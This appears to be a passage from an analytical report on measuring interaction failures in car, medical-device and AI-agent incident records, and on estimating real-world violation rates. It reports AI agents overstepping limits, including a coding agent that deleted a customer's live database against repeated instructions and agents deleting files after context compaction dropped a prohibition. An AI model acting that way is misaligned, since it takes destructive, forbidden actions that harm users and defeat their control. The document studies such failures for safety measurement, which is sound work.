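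*The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) contains 487 public reports about agents and other autonomous systems. In 92 of them, something went wrong without an attacker, and 87 of those caused real harm. The registry records which part of a system was involved, such as a memory store or a plug-in, but has no category for one feature disrupting another. It also lists the tools available to the agent as "unknown" in all 487 records, so readers can't tell from the registry alone what would have happened if an agent had had one fewer tool.

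Both collections include a July 2025 incident in which Replit's coding agent deleted a customer's live database after the customer had repeatedly told it not to make any changes. One possible explanation is that the instruction was no longer in the agent's context window, but neither collection's coding scheme records whether it was.

The table gives examples of where an interaction failure could end up in these collections.

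| Collection | Category | What it could hide |
|---|---|---|
| Car recalls (Van Eikema Hommes) | Needed action missing | A warning that stops because another feature has taken over its output |
| Medical devices (Wallace and Kuhn) | Other | A log that uses up the memory an alarm needs |
| AI incidents (Wang and colleagues) | Boundary violation | An agent that deletes files after a summary drops the rule against it |
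| Agent incidents (Kumar and colleagues) | Cascading failures | A mistaken note in memory that affects later sessions |

Many studies also assign each failure to one main cause. *The CASE Framework* (2026) sorted 62 agent failures by the system layer where the main cause lay. Of the 52 failures in the largest group, 43 also had a cause in engineering operations, so counting only main causes would have hidden these combinations.

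Classifying failures by where the repair was made causes a similar problem. Timperley and colleagues studied 221 bugs in seven robotics systems. According to *From Ambiguous Tickets to Ranked Hypotheses* (2026), they found that failures often involved several components even when the repair changed only one file. Google corrected one line of Android's emergency-call code, so such a scheme would record that failure as an ordinary sorting error and leave out Teams's involvement. *Reflections on Software Failure Analysis* (2022), a review of published failure studies, found only one study that reported using an established method to identify root causes.

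### A rule for counting interaction failures

Investigators could make these collections more useful by asking whether each failure would have occurred if the product had never had the convenience feature and everything else had been the same. They would answer yes, no or unknown, and only failures marked "no" would count as interaction failures.

The words "never had" matter because switching a feature off may not undo what it has already done. Switching off a car's logging, for example, would not repair a memory chip that the logging had worn. A Drupal user reported that pages with new comments stopped working after he used the Rules module to add an automatic message. Deleting the message and disabling Rules made no difference, and the pages worked again only when he disabled comments. Someone who tested only by switching Rules off would probably have concluded that it had nothing to do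 with the fault.

*Causality in Configurable Software Systems* (2022) gives a more formal test, which finds the smallest sets of feature settings that are enough to produce a failure. An interaction is necessary only if every such set involves at least two features. This test can miss interactions with safety-critical functions because those functions are usually present in every version of a product. If every phone has emergency calling, whether Teams is installed is the only setting that differs, and the fault may appear to involve only one feature.

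Atlee describes a case that is easy to classify under the counting rule. A car's wheels lose their grip on a slippery road while cruise control is holding a set speed. The system increases engine power to maintain that speed, the driver feels a sudden acceleration, and the car becomes hard to control. Without cruise control, the car would not add power on its own, so this is an interaction failure. The remedy is to advise drivers not to use cruise control on slippery roads, which in effect removes the feature when it is dangerous.

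The 2010 Toyota Prius is a doubtful case. The car would probably not have lost braking force without regenerative braking, but regenerative braking may not count as a convenience feature, because it is part of the braking system and recovering energy is a major reason people buy hybrids. An investigator might reasonably classify the failure as a design error in one complicated controller.

Even if the Prius fault counts as an interaction failure, some of the 62 reported crashes might not, because those cars might have crashed on a rough or slippery road anyway. Investigators would have to ask whether each crash would have happened without the fault, and the answer would often be "unknown", as it is for Swissair 111.

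When some cases are unknown, researchers can still give a useful count by reporting a range. If 20 of 200 failures are clearly interactions and another 30 are uncertain, the share is between 10% and 25%. Kumar and colleagues did this for records in which the agent's role was open to dispute. Depending on how they classified those records, the share of agent-caused events with real harm ranged from 27% to 42%.

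The rule counts the failures a feature causes, but not those it prevents. About half of the 98 bugs in the database mentioned above appeared only when at least one relevant feature was disabled. An assistant's memory may similarly cause some unsafe answers and prevent others, so anyone deciding whether to remove it would need to count both.

### From test results to rates in use

Experiments can establish causes better than incident reports, because researchers can run the same task with and without a feature. But they have to choose tasks in which failures are common enough to measure. In the simulated inbox test, deletions occurred in 30% of sessions, but every session included compaction, a rule against deleting and a tool for deleting. Most real sessions probably lack at least one of these conditions.

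To estimate a rate in use, a company would have to multiply the test result by how often the conditions occur:

rate = c × p × v

Suppose, using invented numbers, that 5% of sessions undergo compaction (c), 10% of those carry a standing prohibition (p), and the agent violates the prohibition in 30% of those (v). The rate is then 0.05 × 0.10 × 0.30 = 0.0015, or 1.5 violations per 1,000 sessions, which is 1/200 of the 30% rate in the test.

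Measuring p among compacted sessions is important because people who work with an agent for hours may give it more rules than people who ask one question. If 10% of all sessions contained a prohibition but 30% of compacted ones did, the rate would be 4.5 per 1,000.

Some agents would also break the rule without compaction. If they did so in 10% of comparable sessions, there would still be 0.5 violations per 1,000 sessions. Compaction would then cause only 1 of the 1.5 violations per 1,000 sessions.

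The next table shows how much the estimate depends on the inputs, all of which are again invented.

| Estimate | Sessions compacted | Of those, with a prohibition | Of those, violated | Violations per 1,000 sessions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 1% | 2% | 5% | 0.01 |
| Middle | 5% | 10% | 30% | 1.5 |
| High | 20% | 30% | 50% | 30 |

The high estimate is 3,000 times the low one, and none of the inputs is obviously impossible. More laboratory tests would help narrow down v, but only usage data can supply c and p. The calculation also gives all violations equal weight, although deleting an unwanted newsletter is much less serious than deleting a company's database.

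A rate of 1.5 violations per 1,000 sessions would be easy to miss before release. A developer who tried 100 ordinary sessions would have an 86% chance of seeing no violations (0.9985¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.86), and would need about 2,000 sessions for a 95% chance of seeing at least one. Yet a product with a million sessions a day would produce about 1,500 violations daily.

Tests can also leave out this kind of failure. Kumar and colleagues found that all 1,054 tests in InjecAgent, a widely used set of agent security tests, involved instructions planted by an attacker. Good results on InjecAgent would therefore reveal little about the accidents in their registry that happened without an attacker.

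### Why public reports cannot supply the rate

Public reports miss most of the failures that companies discover and fix privately. *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (2026) notes that the main AI incident databases draw on news coverage and do not provide a full count of such repairs. Car recalls are also an incomplete record, since many problems lead only to a warranty repair or a notice to mechanics. Even when a regulator investigates, most of its evidence may come from the manufacturer. About 94% of NHTSA's reports of failed Tesla touchscreens came from the company itself.

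Researchers can also overlook incidents that are already in a database. Wang and colleagues checked 280 of the records their search had not selected and found 23 that belonged in their study. If the other unselected records were similar, the search missed about 230 relevant incidents, compared with the 695 it found.

Publicity affects which incidents become known. Of the 336 records in which Kumar and colleagues judged that a generative AI system had acted, 75 first appeared on a single security researcher's website. Real harm occurred in 24% of the 336 records, and in 40% of those that remained when they left out the ten largest sources. Many of the records were demonstrations by security researchers, which seldom hurt anyone. Kumar and colleagues work for a company that sells security products for agents, which they acknowledge as a conflict of interest.

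The mix of sources can create misleading patterns. Among the same 336 records, real harm occurred in 8% of those involving simple assistants and 54% of those involving fully autonomous systems. But the records on assistants were mostly demonstrations and reports of security flaws, while those on autonomous systems included many more real accidents and attacks. Adjusting the full registry so that each group had the same mix of reports gave figures of 42% for assistants and 45% for fully autonomous systems.

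Even a complete list of incidents would not provide a failure rate without the number of times people used the product. If the 92 failures without an attacker came from a million agent sessions, the rate would be 92 per million, but it would be 1,000 times lower if they came from a billion. The lack of usage data also makes trends hard to interpret. *The CASE Framework* includes nine failures from 2024 and 37 from 2025, but use of agents and press interest in them may also have grown.

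Aviation has collected safety reports for much longer and faces the same limit. According to Kumar and colleagues, NASA warns that the voluntary aviation reports it receives cannot show how often problems occur or whether they are becoming more common.

### What companies would need to publish

AI companies could estimate these rates from their own records, and could publish totals without revealing anybody's conversations. For compaction, the most useful figures would be:

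- the number of sessions, and the share that underwent compaction;
- the share of compacted sessions that contained a standing constraint, by type of task;
- the number of violations with and without compaction, including attempts that other software blocked;
- the harm that resulted, and whether the user could undo it.

For serious incidents, investigators would also need to know which features were active and what was in the context window. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) proposes looking for causes in an agent's design and training, its inputs and surroundings, and its errors of understanding or decision-making. A report that named only the model would leave out the inputs, where many interactions begin.

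Comparing users who have a feature with users who don't could mislead, because people who choose memory or run long sessions may also take on riskier tasks. A company could get better evidence by turning off an optional feature for a random group of users who had agreed to take part. If violations fell from 1.5 to 0.5 per 1,000 sessions, as in the invented example, the company would need about 16,000 sessions in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. A large company could collect that many quickly.

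Identifying the violations would be harder, because software would have to recognise a standing constraint in ordinary language and decide whether the agent had broken it. Suppose a detector caught 90% of real violations and wrongly flagged 1% of other sessions. In 100,000 sessions with 150 violations, it would flag 135 violations and about 1,000 sessions without one, so only about 12% of its alarms would be correct. To publish a credible rate, the company would need people to check a sample of sessions, including some the detector had not flagged. These reviewers would be reading private conversations, so the company would first need users' permission or a reliable way to remove personal details.
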